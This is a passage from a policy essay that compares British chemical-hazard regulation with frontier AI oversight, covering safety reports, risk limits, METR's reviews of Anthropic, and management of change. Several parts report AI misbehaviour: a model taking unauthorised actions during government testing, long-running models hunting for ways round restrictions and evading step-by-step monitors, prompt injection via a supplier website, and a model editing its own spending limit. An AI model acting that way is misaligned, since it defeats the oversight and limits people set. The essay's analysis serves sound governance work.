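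The directive did not protect European companies from competitors elsewhere, and waiting for it helped to delay Britain's own rules. This suggests that a country should draft its legal duty so that other countries can adopt it, and should avoid making companies write the same report twice. The UK could, for instance, accept the model report that a developer already prepares for the EU and ask to see it a month before release. California and New York similarly allow developers to satisfy their incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard. The committee wants to go further and is seeking evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which the UK could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

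Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate because their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own machines, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The case for examining a model before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and the committee asks for stronger safeguards on irreversible releases. But it also observes that many open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who do not need a British authority's permission to release them.

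A British law could bind developers in Britain that want to publish their models' weights, and companies that host or sell foreign models to British customers. It could also require a utility to study the hazards of a downloaded model before using it in any work involving chlorine. It could not stop a determined criminal from obtaining the same model. Chemical regulation has a comparable limit, since COMAH covers chlorine held at a British works but not chlorine made abroad. Model weights, however, are much easier to copy than chlorine.

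## Who examines the evidence and what counts as safe enough

HSE formed a team of major hazard specialists in 1979, five years before the law required any operator to send it a safety report. The team began with the simpler question of whether a council should allow houses or a school near a hazardous site.

Barrell, who worked in the team, called this "a very public learning curve". HSE first advised councils to keep a wide zone clear around every plant. It then adjusted the zone to the distance a fire or gas cloud could reach, and later began to allow for how likely the accident was. People challenged the advice in settings from church halls to public inquiries, and some accused HSE of being a major cause of land blight. The specialists therefore had several years' practice in defending their judgements before the first compulsory report arrived. The Atomic Energy Authority also helped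 them, doing 17 person-years of work for HSE annually.

### What the first surveys lacked

HSE also learned from the hazard surveys that some companies sent in before the law required them. Barrell's main complaint was that many of these surveys did not support their key assumptions.

Suppose a pipe leaks chlorine at 1 kg a second. A company that assumes somebody will close the valve within five minutes will report a release of 300 kg, while one that assumes 50 minutes will report 3 tonnes. A team could apply every guide word properly and still assume the wrong time, and an official who sees only the final figure cannot tell that it did.

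HSE therefore wanted companies to justify the size they assumed for each leak and any limit on how long it would last, and to give the source of every failure rate. Some surveys listed corrosion, runaway reactions and operator error as possible causes without discussing them further. Others examined only a few causes in detail, leaving HSE to guess that the managers considered the rest insignificant.

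### How HSE examines a report

The 1999 regulations required HSE and the environment agencies to reach conclusions on every safety report, so they had to decide how to judge them. Britton's *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports* describes how they drafted a manual of criteria and tested it on reports from four volunteer companies. Four teams of assessors spent three months assessing the reports. The trial showed that the assessors needed more guidance on using the criteria and the companies needed more on what to write.

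The inspector who already deals with the site usually leads the examination. The rest of the team might include a mechanical engineer, a specialist in process safety and somebody from the environment agency. Risk assessors check that the operator has identified the possible major accidents. The team reads the whole report but examines only some parts in full. It chooses these mainly by hazard and always includes the accident scenarios. Assessors rarely visit the site at this stage unless they suspect a serious deficiency. Over the following years, inspectors check whether the plant matches its description in the report. The operator can discuss the draft conclusions before they become final.

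Britton expected assessors to take up to six months to examine a new site's second report. That is far longer than the 30 days for which American officials may see an AI model before release, even though a chemical plant usually resembles others the assessors have seen.

The operator must "demonstrate" that it has taken all necessary measures. HSE understood this to mean making a case, which is a lower standard than proof beyond doubt. HSE's conclusions do not certify that a site is safe.

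HSE charges each operator the full cost of the time officials spend on its site. Industry representatives meet the regulators every year to discuss how the charges work. An operator that dislikes its assessors' conclusions still has to pay, and it cannot hire different assessors.

### Why reports came back

By 2003 the authorities had received all the reports due under the new rules, from more than 350 sites. Britton (2003), in *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports*, says the authorities initially returned up to 30% of them for further work. The operators had failed to make the case that their sites were safe, or to show that they could not do more, though the sites were not necessarily unsafe.

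Many reports described possible accidents and safety measures without connecting them. A company might list a high-level alarm, an inspection programme and a training course, then assert that it needed no other measures. The assessor could not tell which would stop a tank from overflowing. Other companies referred to an internal standard without explaining what it covered. Britton suggested a table linking each hazard to its consequences and the measures against it, much like a HAZOP worksheet.

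Operators were also reluctant to estimate how many people each accident could kill or injure, because the figures would go on a public register. But without these estimates, nobody could judge whether a further precaution was worth its cost.

Britton worried that the reports could become an expensive paper exercise, and thought their main benefit came from the work of preparing them. He gave the example of a steelworks that handled carbide, which can cause an explosion if it gets wet. While preparing its report, the company noticed that railway wagons were carrying snow into the unloading hall, where it melted into puddles.

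The distinction between an unsafe plant and an inadequate safety case also matters for AI. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or any weaker one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An HSE assessor might well have sent back a report with these weaknesses.

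### Reasonably practicable and tolerable

A good case still leaves open how much risk is acceptable. British law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Britton turns this into two questions for the operator: "What more can I do? Why am I not doing it?" At a site with small hazards, following recognised good practice usually answers both. At a more dangerous site, the operator may have to calculate whether the cost of a further measure is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

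Suppose a tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten people, and a better shut-off system would reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000. The number of deaths it would prevent, on average, is

10 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.0009 a year,

or 0.018 over 20 years. HSE's guide for assessors gives £1 million as an example of the value society puts on preventing a death, which makes the benefit £18,000. If the system costs £30,000, the operator should probably still install it, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so. If it costs £2 million, the operator can probably leave it out. The guide does not fix a ratio at which the disproportion becomes gross. That depends on the site, and especially on how many people the worst accident could kill.

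HSE makes this comparison only between two limits. If a member of the public faces more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, the risk is intolerable and the operator cannot cite cost as a reason not to reduce it. Below 1 in a million, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable. Where several sites endanger the same person, their combined risk must stay under the upper limit.

The second Canvey study put the highest individual risk at about 1 in 29,000 a year, and HSE decided that the companies did not have to reduce it further. Critics thought HSE was accepting too much risk. HSE conceded that others might reasonably disagree, but said it was not tied to a particular number and that nobody should automatically apply its judgement on Canvey elsewhere. Barrell likewise believed there could be "no single target of acceptability".

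Individual risk does not measure how many people could die in one accident. HSE therefore has a separate limit for large accidents. The chance that a single major industrial activity will kill 50 or more people at once should be less than 1 in 5,000 a year.

This sounds very safe, but the risks from different activities add up. If twenty activities are each right at the limit, then

20 × 1/5,000 = 1/250,

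so the country should expect one such accident in about 250 years, and the chance of one in any decade is about 4%. If each of 350 sites had one activity at the limit, the average interval would be about 14 years. Most sites should be well below it, because operators have to keep reducing the risk while that is reasonably practicable, and some sites could not kill 50 people at all. The limit marks the worst that HSE will tolerate and is a poor target.

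### Fifty deaths in AI law

California's SB 53 also uses the number 50, but it counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an incident with two deaths and 49 serious injuries would be large enough. The bigger difference is that it sets no tolerable frequency for such an incident, or for one that causes more than $1 billion of damage. The law covers any "foreseeable and material risk", so one company could decide that a risk of 1 in 100 a year is not "material", while another could worry about 1 in 100,000. Anthropic's draft federal bill reportedly has the same gap.

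Legislators could copy HSE's figure, but they would have to decide what counts as one activity. If each of seven developers counts as one activity and is exactly at the limit, the average interval between accidents is about 700 years. If each model counts separately and each developer has six in use, the interval falls to about 120 years. Counting by model therefore allows six times as much risk under the same limit.

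HSE's limits on individual risk would be of little use for frontier AI. A chemical plant endangers mainly the people who live near it, but an AI model might endanger anyone in the country. If an accident killed 50 people once in 5,000 years, and the risk were spread evenly over about 69 million people, each person's risk of death would be roughly 1 in 7 billion a year. That is thousands of times below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, so the limits would never restrict the developer.

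A single figure for accidents that kill 50 people is also too crude when an accident could kill many more. HSE uses curves that plot the number of deaths against the frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 5,000 people would have to be rarer than once in 500,000 years. AI developers worry about engineered pandemics, which could kill far more.

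No AI developer could convincingly show that it meets even the limit for 50 deaths. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 5,000 a year, a company would need about 15,000 years of operation without such an accident. A chemical company doesn't have that record either, so its engineers estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pipes, valves and pumps, which have been used in large numbers for decades. Even these rates were "scarce and unreliable" in 1984, according to Barrell, and data on human error were worse. An estimate of 1 in 5,000 for a chemical plant may be badly wrong, but an assessor can ask where each part of it came from. An AI developer has few comparable rates to combine.

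Developers mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. A blog post on security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in its previous report to "low". If "very low" meant 1 in 100,000 a year and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, the risk would have crossed HSE's limit for large accidents. Readers can't tell from the words alone whether the risk crossed that limit.

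HSE expects risk assessments to be more quantitative as the possible death toll rises. Frontier AI is difficult to regulate in this way because its risk estimates are among the least reliable, even though it has some of the highest possible death tolls.

The two ALARP questions are still useful without numbers. An assessor could have asked OpenAI what more it could do to isolate its cybersecurity tests, and why it wasn't doing it. But ALARP might rarely justify a delay if the assessor counts only the deaths in the legal definition. If a month's extra work on safeguards reduced the chance of an accident that kills 50 people from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 5,000, it would prevent 0.04 deaths a year on average, worth £40,000 at HSE's example value. A large developer could easily lose thousands of times that by releasing a model a month late. An upper limit would justify the delay whatever it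 cost, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is above the limit.

### Government examiners

The UK's AI Security Institute probably comes closest to HSE's specialists, although unlike HSE it is not a regulator. It tests models itself and sometimes gets versions that customers never see. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and with deliberate access to the internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. HSE's assessors can judge a report on a chlorine works without releasing any chlorine, but an AI examiner may have to run the dangerous model, so the examiner's test environment needs a hazard study too.

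Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. The department has shown that it can stop a model but has not told developers what evidence would satisfy it. The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal position. It could ask developers the questions that HSE asks operators, although for some models it would do so after release.

None of these bodies would need a large staff just to read the reports. If seven developers each released six models a year, and four assessors spent a month on each report, the work would take 14 person-years annually, slightly less than HSE was buying from the Atomic Energy Authority in 1984. Testing the models would take more people. Even a small staff might be hard to recruit, because the developers want to hire the same specialists. Governments could recover the cost from developers, as HSE does from operators.

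### METR and the private evaluators

Private groups already do some of this work. METR examined the risk from AI agents inside four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Its access depends on what each company agrees to. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, along with 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

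In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

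They accepted the low rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. A chemical engineer might similarly accept that a badly maintained tank is safe because it is nearly empty. The argument fails once somebody fills the tank, and Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

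Anthropic had announced better access for independent evaluators five days earlier. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does, and is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

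The extra access soon led to a more specific disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR drew on extensive private data, much of which the public could not see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. The October reviewers had seen much less, and Anthropic had redacted nothing.

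Some secrecy is reasonable, since chemical companies have trade secrets too. But readers of the November study have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it, so METR's independence matters more as its access grows.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for this role. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially under the company's published criteria, but these criteria would not exclude a friend or former housemate.

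The criticism about independence would apply to some extent to any examiner, because few people understand frontier models and many of those who do have worked together. HSE relied on industry in a similar way, and wrote guidance with the Chemical Industries Association on how much detail a safety report should contain. Friendly relations are less dangerous when the examiner has legal powers and the company cannot end the arrangement.

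The harder problem is that outside evaluators lack authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the official supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. When METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in October, no law required the company to improve the report or to hold back a model until it had. An HSE team that reached the same conclusion about a chemical site could require the operator to do more work on its case, and a new site could not open until the team had sent its conclusions.

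## Changes made after the analysis

HSE's assessors assess a plant as its operator has described it, and the operator then keeps changing the plant. The Flixborough explosion followed a repair that nobody had properly designed. Engineers now call the control of such alterations "management of change".

### ICI's procedure for modifications

The Court of Inquiry's rule was that modifications should meet the original plant's standards. The rule could help only if a manager recognised a job as a modification and worked out what else it might affect.

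Managers and engineers in ICI's Petrochemicals Division met nearly every week from February 1975 to discuss accidents that modifications had caused. Kletz (1976) set out the results in *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?*. On one tank, someone had closed off the 6-inch vent, leaving a 3-inch opening in its place. The opening blocked, compressed air burst the tank, and two men died. In another case, a branch from the top of an air main had supplied breathing masks for thirty years. Everyone had forgotten why it came off the top, and workers renewing the main moved it to the bottom. Water in the main then ran into the branch, and a man inside a vessel got water in his face.

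The division's procedure went roughly as follows:

1. Decide whether the job is a modification. ICI counted any change to the equipment that might affect the flow, temperature, pressure, composition or corrosiveness of the contents, and applied the same principles to new raw materials or operating conditions.
2. Ask whether the change is necessary, whether it is worth the cost and what else would do.
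3. Study it. Two or three people fill in a form together, marking everything the change affects and answering 18 questions, for example about relief valves and alarms.
4. Get written approval from a competent manager and engineer, however cheap or temporary the change.
5. Have them inspect the finished work.

Kletz thought a full HAZOP too cumbersome for minor modifications, because a plant cannot assemble a team for every small job. But Turney quotes an article in the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, published within months of Flixborough, that called for thorough HAZOPs even for minor changes. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* takes a middle position, recommending that a company have written rules on what level of HAZOP, if any, a change needs, based on the hazard, the extent of the change and the worst accident it could cause. It also recommends that a competent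 person other than the HAZOP's chairman choose the level.

Kletz also wanted engineers to avoid the word "temporary". At one plant in 1972, staff replaced a worn vessel with a temporary bypass 36 inches across. They designed the pipe and its supports in the drawing office and examined the connected equipment for the same wear. The job took nine days, several days longer than Nypro's.

Kletz (2003) writes in *The Management of Organisational Change* that companies soon applied similar controls to process changes, but took several decades to extend them to changes in staff and organisation. Turney doubts that even today's procedures would necessarily have caught the change in Nypro's organisation. That change came about because the works engineer resigned, so nobody at Nypro had proposed it for review.

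### Revising the safety report

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* require an operator to review its safety report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident, after an important change to how it manages safety, or when new knowledge about safety justifies it. The operator must also review the report and send the authority any revisions before making a modification that could significantly affect major accident hazards.

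The operator must wait for a reply only if a modification changes the inventory. A bypass like Nypro's might require a revised report, but if it added no cyclohexane to the site, the operator could fit it without waiting.

The 1999 regulations had similar review duties, but operators seem to have rarely acted on them at first. Beals (2004), an HSE inspector, wrote in *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8* that the authorities had seen "little evidence" of revisions prompted by change and had received far fewer than expected. Operators had been busy getting their first reports through assessment, and many did not know which changes counted as significant. Some believed they had to resubmit the whole report every five years, which the law did not require.

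Beals thought operators probably were reviewing their risk assessments when they changed their plants, but were not putting the results in their safety reports. Few companies used the report to run the site, and many saw it as a hurdle to clear. HSE wanted the five-year review to become a backstop for catching small changes that mattered only in combination.

The habit seems to have lasted. Stoker's *COMAH* (2009) warned operators against leaving the review until the last minute, and SLR Consulting's *COMAH safety reports* still describes most companies as waiting for the five-year deadline. The consultancy may have an interest in finding companies that need help, but its account fits what HSE saw in 2004.

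### What can change in an AI system

A five-year interval would be too long for AI, since few models stay in service that long. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also update a report when they have reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. But it has up to five working days after confirming the updated report to give it to the AI Office, so customers may have the new version before the AI Office has the report.

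Six kinds of change could invalidate an earlier analysis.

| Change | What to study again | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour, and whether it still refuses what it should | The developer, or a customer who retrains the model, using the developer's tests |
| New tools or permissions | Everything the model can now reach, and the worst it could do there | Whoever grants the permission, with the developer's evidence about the model |
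| Longer running without supervision | Whether the model still follows its instructions after many hours, and whether monitoring catches a harmful series of harmless-looking steps | The developer for the model, and the customer for its own means of stopping it |
| Weaker safeguards | Every hazard that the safeguard controlled | Whoever runs the safeguard, with approval from somebody who gains nothing by removing it |
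| Combination with other software | What passes between the programs, and which safeguards rely on each other | The company that combines them, with help from the suppliers |
| Release of weights | Every hazard that the developer controls by limiting access, monitoring use or withdrawing the model | The developer and an outside examiner, before release |

The developer may not know about some of these changes, and an analysis can go out of date even if the model itself stays the same. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company will update a report if, for example, it integrates the model into its own systems in a riskier way. The framework does not mention a customer who connects the model to a bank account. OpenAI also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, because better software around the model may bring out more of them.

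Letting models run for longer has already caused problems. OpenAI found that its earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but a model built for long tasks often kept looking for a way round it. Its models also got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Controls that checked one action at a time could miss a series of steps that nobody would have approved as a whole, so staff built a monitor that reviews the whole series. They tested it by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A developer could keep a collection of past failures and replay them after every change, although a model will not always repeat the same mistake.

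### A chat assistant that learns to shop

Suppose that, after a short hazard study, a chain of garden centres starts using a model to answer staff questions about plants and suppliers. A year later, the chain lets the same model, which has not been retrained, run code on the company's server and place orders of up to £500 each.

| Part of the first analysis | After the change |
|---|---|
| Tests of what the model knows, for example about poisons | Still valid as a minimum, but the model may be able to do more by running software |
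| Filters on dangerous questions and answers | Still valid for conversation, but untested on code |
| The developer's protection of the weights against theft | Still valid |
| The rate of mistakes in answers | A reasonable first estimate, but mistakes now have different consequences |
| A member of staff reads each answer before acting on it | No longer true |
| In an emergency, switch off the chat | Not enough, because orders and running programs may continue |

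The loss of the human reader probably matters most, and the chain could easily overlook it. It may never have listed its own staff as a safeguard, much as everyone at ICI had forgotten why the air branch came off the top of the pipe. If one answer in 500 gives a wrong quantity and staff catch nine mistakes out of ten, one order in 5,000 goes out wrong, which at 200 orders a week is one every 25 weeks. Without the reader, the same model error rate would produce a wrong order every two and a half weeks.

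The new study can concentrate on the new powers. A team applying the guide word MORE to the spending would notice that the £500 limit applies to each order but doesn't restrict the number of orders, so 200 orders could cost £100,000. If the limit is in a file on the server where the model runs code, the model may be able to change it. A supplier's website might also contain hidden instructions for the model to buy something. The chain could deal with much of this by asking its bank to enforce a weekly limit on total spending.

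If the developer has already tested the model with these tools, it need not repeat the work. If it tested only conversation, its evidence does not cover the chain's new use, and the chain should not switch on the tools until somebody has tested the model with them. If the developer itself offers code and payments as a new feature, it should do those tests before any customer can turn the feature on.

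### When the first analysis should fall due

A chlorine works under construction contains no chlorine, so the report written before construction deals with a danger still months or years away. But a model acquires its abilities while the developer is building it, and it can do harm during tests, as the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and, according to eWeek, Meta show.

Under HSE's guidance on chemical reactions, a company should analyse the hazards during early research, before it moves to a pilot plant, before full-scale manufacture, and whenever it modifies the process. These stages suit AI better than an analysis only before start-up. An AI developer could likewise write up its studies before training, internal use and public release as three reports.

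Before training, the developer can only guess the model's abilities, but it knows the training tasks, the planned computing power and how its computers connect to the outside world. That is enough for a first report, as it is under COMAH before construction, and a risky connection is easiest to remove at this stage. One report could cover many training runs on the same system, just as one safety report covers many batches at a chemical plant. But the guess becomes less reliable as the model improves, so the developer would also need to run checks during training. Developers following the EU code are already expected to run lighter tests at chosen points, such as after a set amount of training compute.

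Before internal use, the developer has its first test results and can study what its staff will let the model access. The last report, before public release, can draw on what went wrong during internal use. This report would be the easiest to combine with a compulsory wait, because by then the developer has a particular model and a launch date. A wait before internal use would be harder to manage, since staff may try several versions in a week. A report covering a type of access, such as access to the company's source code, would avoid a separate wait for each version.

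### Weights that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall published weights, because every download is a complete working copy that its owner can run offline and train further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep using it.

COMAH's duty to review a report after new discoveries is useful because the operator can still change the plant. A developer that discovers a danger six months after publishing a model's weights can warn people, but cannot add a safeguard to the copies they have downloaded. Its analysis before release therefore has to cover changes that other people will make later, including removing the safeguards, retraining the model and adding tools. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code's protections against unauthorised access last only until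 public release or decommissioning. Protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone may download them.

A developer could offer the model on its own computers for a few months before publishing the weights. That would reveal problems in ordinary use, but testers would still have to remove the safeguards to see what a malicious user could do.

Published weights do have one advantage for management of change. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep the exact version it has studied. If it rents a model instead, the developer may change it.

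### Screening changes by size

Developers can change their models, and the software around them, many times a year. If every change needed a full study, they would have to either update less often, even to fix safety problems, or fill in the forms without thinking. Beals saw a similar danger in the "living safety report", which an operator revises with each change, because constant revision could become bureaucratic without making anyone safer.

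Screening removes most of this burden. If a developer makes 250 changes a year and a full study takes 40 person-days, studying them all would take 10,000 person-days. If 220 changes need only an hour's check, 25 need two days and five need the full study, the total falls to about 280 person-days. Some changes might also never be made. ICI found that its procedure led to fewer modifications as well as better ones, and Kletz did not regard the reduction as a loss.

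It is hard to decide which changes count as small. Many of ICI's accidents followed jobs so cheap that they needed no financial approval, so cost was a poor guide. A developer could instead ask whether a change gives the model new access, weakens a safeguard, lets it run for longer or retrains it. The first three are fairly easy to check. Retraining is harder to screen because the amount of training does not reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour will change. The developer therefore has to test the result.

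Small changes also accumulate. If a developer updates a model every two weeks and accepts any update that raises its score on a dangerous task by 2% or less, the score could rise by about 67% in a year (1.02²⁶ ≈ 1.67). The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one it studied in full.

An urgent fix can be released first and checked afterwards. During start-ups, ICI had a "modifications man", often from the design team, who was not under pressure to get the plant running and who checked each morning the changes made overnight. An AI developer could give this job to someone who is not responsible for the launch date, and set its release software to reject any version without a screening record.

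The regulator would also need to see those records. In 2004, when a review led to no revision, operators had to tell the authorities only if it was the five-year review. So when HSE heard nothing about a change, it could not tell whether the operator had judged the change harmless or never considered it. A developer could send the regulator a list of the changes it decided not to study, with a one-line reason for each, and officials could check a few.

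## Evidence on whether compulsory hazard analysis prevents accidents

A law that requires hazard analysis prevents an accident only if the analysis finds the hazard, the company deals with it, and the company would not have done so without the law. Several researchers have measured how many hazards a study finds. There is less evidence on what companies do with the findings, and very little on whether the law itself reduces accidents.

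### How many hazards a study finds

Nobody has a complete list of a plant's hazards to check a HAZOP against, so researchers compare its findings with other evidence, such as the results of other methods, a second team's results or later accidents.

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) used other methods in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, which covers a unit that Grindsted Products, a Danish company, was building to separate methanol from another chemical in batches. A small team that included the unit's design engineer and the plant's safety officer held a HAZOP, then went through the operating procedure using "action error analysis", considering what would happen if an operator did each step too early, too late, for too long, to the wrong object and so on. Two quicker checks followed.

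| Method, in order of use | Person-hours | Share of hazards found so far |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 25 | 35% |
| Action error analysis | 45 | 99% |
| Hazard tree, a checklist built from about 2,000 accident reports | 1.5 | 99.5% |
| Safety officer's checks | 24 | 100% |

The percentages refer to about 200 hazards that someone could have found from the drawings. Staff found another 20 or so only when they checked and tested the finished plant, so the HAZOP had found just under a third of all the hazards known by then.

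The HAZOP did badly partly because the team held it before anyone had written the operating procedure. On a batch plant the normal state changes from step to step, and a team without the procedure is unlikely to ask about a valve left open in the previous step. A HAZOP of a continuous plant might well do better. The 100% is also correct only if these few people had found everything by the end.

One result goes against ICI's dislike of checklists. For this HAZOP, the team added a printed list of possible causes to its forms and recorded 19 potential disturbances, compared with nine in an earlier HAZOP of similar equipment without the list. Taylor and colleagues thought the list helped most towards the end of a long study, when imagination and patience were running out.

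They also point out that the share of hazards found can differ from the share of risk found. Suppose a plant has 99 hazards that could each cost £10,000 and one that could cost £10 million, all equally likely. A team that misses only the £10 million hazard has found 99% of the hazards, but those account for only 9% of the expected loss.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a database. They judged that analysts who applied four methods, including HAZOP, to the whole plant would have identified 55% of the contributing factors. The share was 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors and 33% for management and information factors.

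These figures cover all four methods together, so HAZOP alone would presumably have scored lower. They are also judgements about hypothetical studies, made by people who knew how each incident had turned out, which probably makes them too high. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. The Flixborough bypass involved both a maintenance job and a design error.

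*PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019), a conference paper on process hazard analyses, reports that competent teams studying the same plant often get different results, though ideally their results would match. It found that teams can make different recommendations for nominally identical processes, even after allowing for differences in method and in their estimates of likelihood and consequences. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, had pairs of equally expert teams study the same unit at several sites, and reports an 80% overlap.

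An overlap can be used to estimate what both teams missed. Suppose each team finds 100 hazards and 80 are on both lists. If the teams searched independently, the estimated total is

100 × 100/80 = 125.

Together they have found 120, so about five remain if the teams' findings are independent, which they seldom are. If neither team has the operating procedure, both will miss the same open valves, their lists will closely match, and the estimate of how many remain will be much too low.

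Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, also compared independent studies of the same object, and attributed omissions partly to HAZOP's search method, which is closer to a rule of thumb than a calculation. Its guide words help people think of hazards but cannot guarantee that they think of them all. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, set a more achievable goal, which was for analysts to know which types of hazard they have not investigated.

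### Language models as HAZOP teams

Engineers have been trying to automate HAZOP since the 1970s. Taylor's *Automated HAZOP revisited* reviews more than 30 years of this work and concludes that it has not displaced the expensive manual method. Pasman and Rogers's *HAZOP* reviews the systems that researchers built from the mid-1990s. The developers of one, called HAZID, judged only about 10 to 30% of its scenarios correct and useful. Other developers claimed much better results, but nobody had tested all the systems on the same plant.

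Early results with language models were similar. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The models could evidently produce worksheets that resembled a HAZOP without doing the analysis well, and an assessor who saw only the worksheets might not notice.

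Those models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble judging risk. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models against 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often described plausible hazards but left out critical details of the situation. They were much worse at rating risk on the industry's standard scale, a task on which the best model scored 0.261 out of 1. They often misjudged how far people could keep the situation under control.

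Drafting a HAZOP has become very cheap. In November, *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) described AI agents that, for about $12 in model charges, designed an ammonia plant and drafted a HAZOP for it with 72 scenarios and 46 actions. No team has reviewed the HAZOP, so nobody knows how much of it is right. At ten minutes per scenario, a review would take 12 hours of meetings and cost far more than the draft.

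Schweidtmann also tested the automatic checks that the agents run on their design files. The checks caught all 19 faults planted by someone who knew the rules behind them, but identified only four of the 12 planted by a separate agent that could not see the rules. For example, they raised no specific warning about a relief valve set to open above its vessel's design pressure. The reviewing agents also ran on the same model as the design agents, so both may have had the same blind spots.

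### What companies do with the findings

The Danish team identified one serious hazard but almost failed to fix it. A single fault in the control computer could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel and release boiling methanol. The team had recorded the general problem months earlier, but the action sheet was ambiguous. Staff made changes that reduced the danger elsewhere, and only during the final checks before regular operation did anyone notice that this valve still had the problem. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse every solution again after choosing it.

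The residue from the distillation went into drums, and staff fitted another safeguard, an interlock that prevented filling unless an empty drum was in position. They later removed the interlock because they needed an extra empty drum to catch drips from the pipe.

The team was running an experiment on safety methods and included the engineer who could change the design. A company that does a study mainly to satisfy a regulator will probably follow up the findings less carefully. Regulators could count overdue actions, but they would miss cases like the methanol valve, where staff had done something and the action looked complete. Pasman and Rogers add that operators usually know little about the HAZOP results for their own plant and sometimes have no access to them.

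The best-known criticism of safety cases as paperwork comes from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The main contractor had handed over its analysis with about 40% of the hazards still open.

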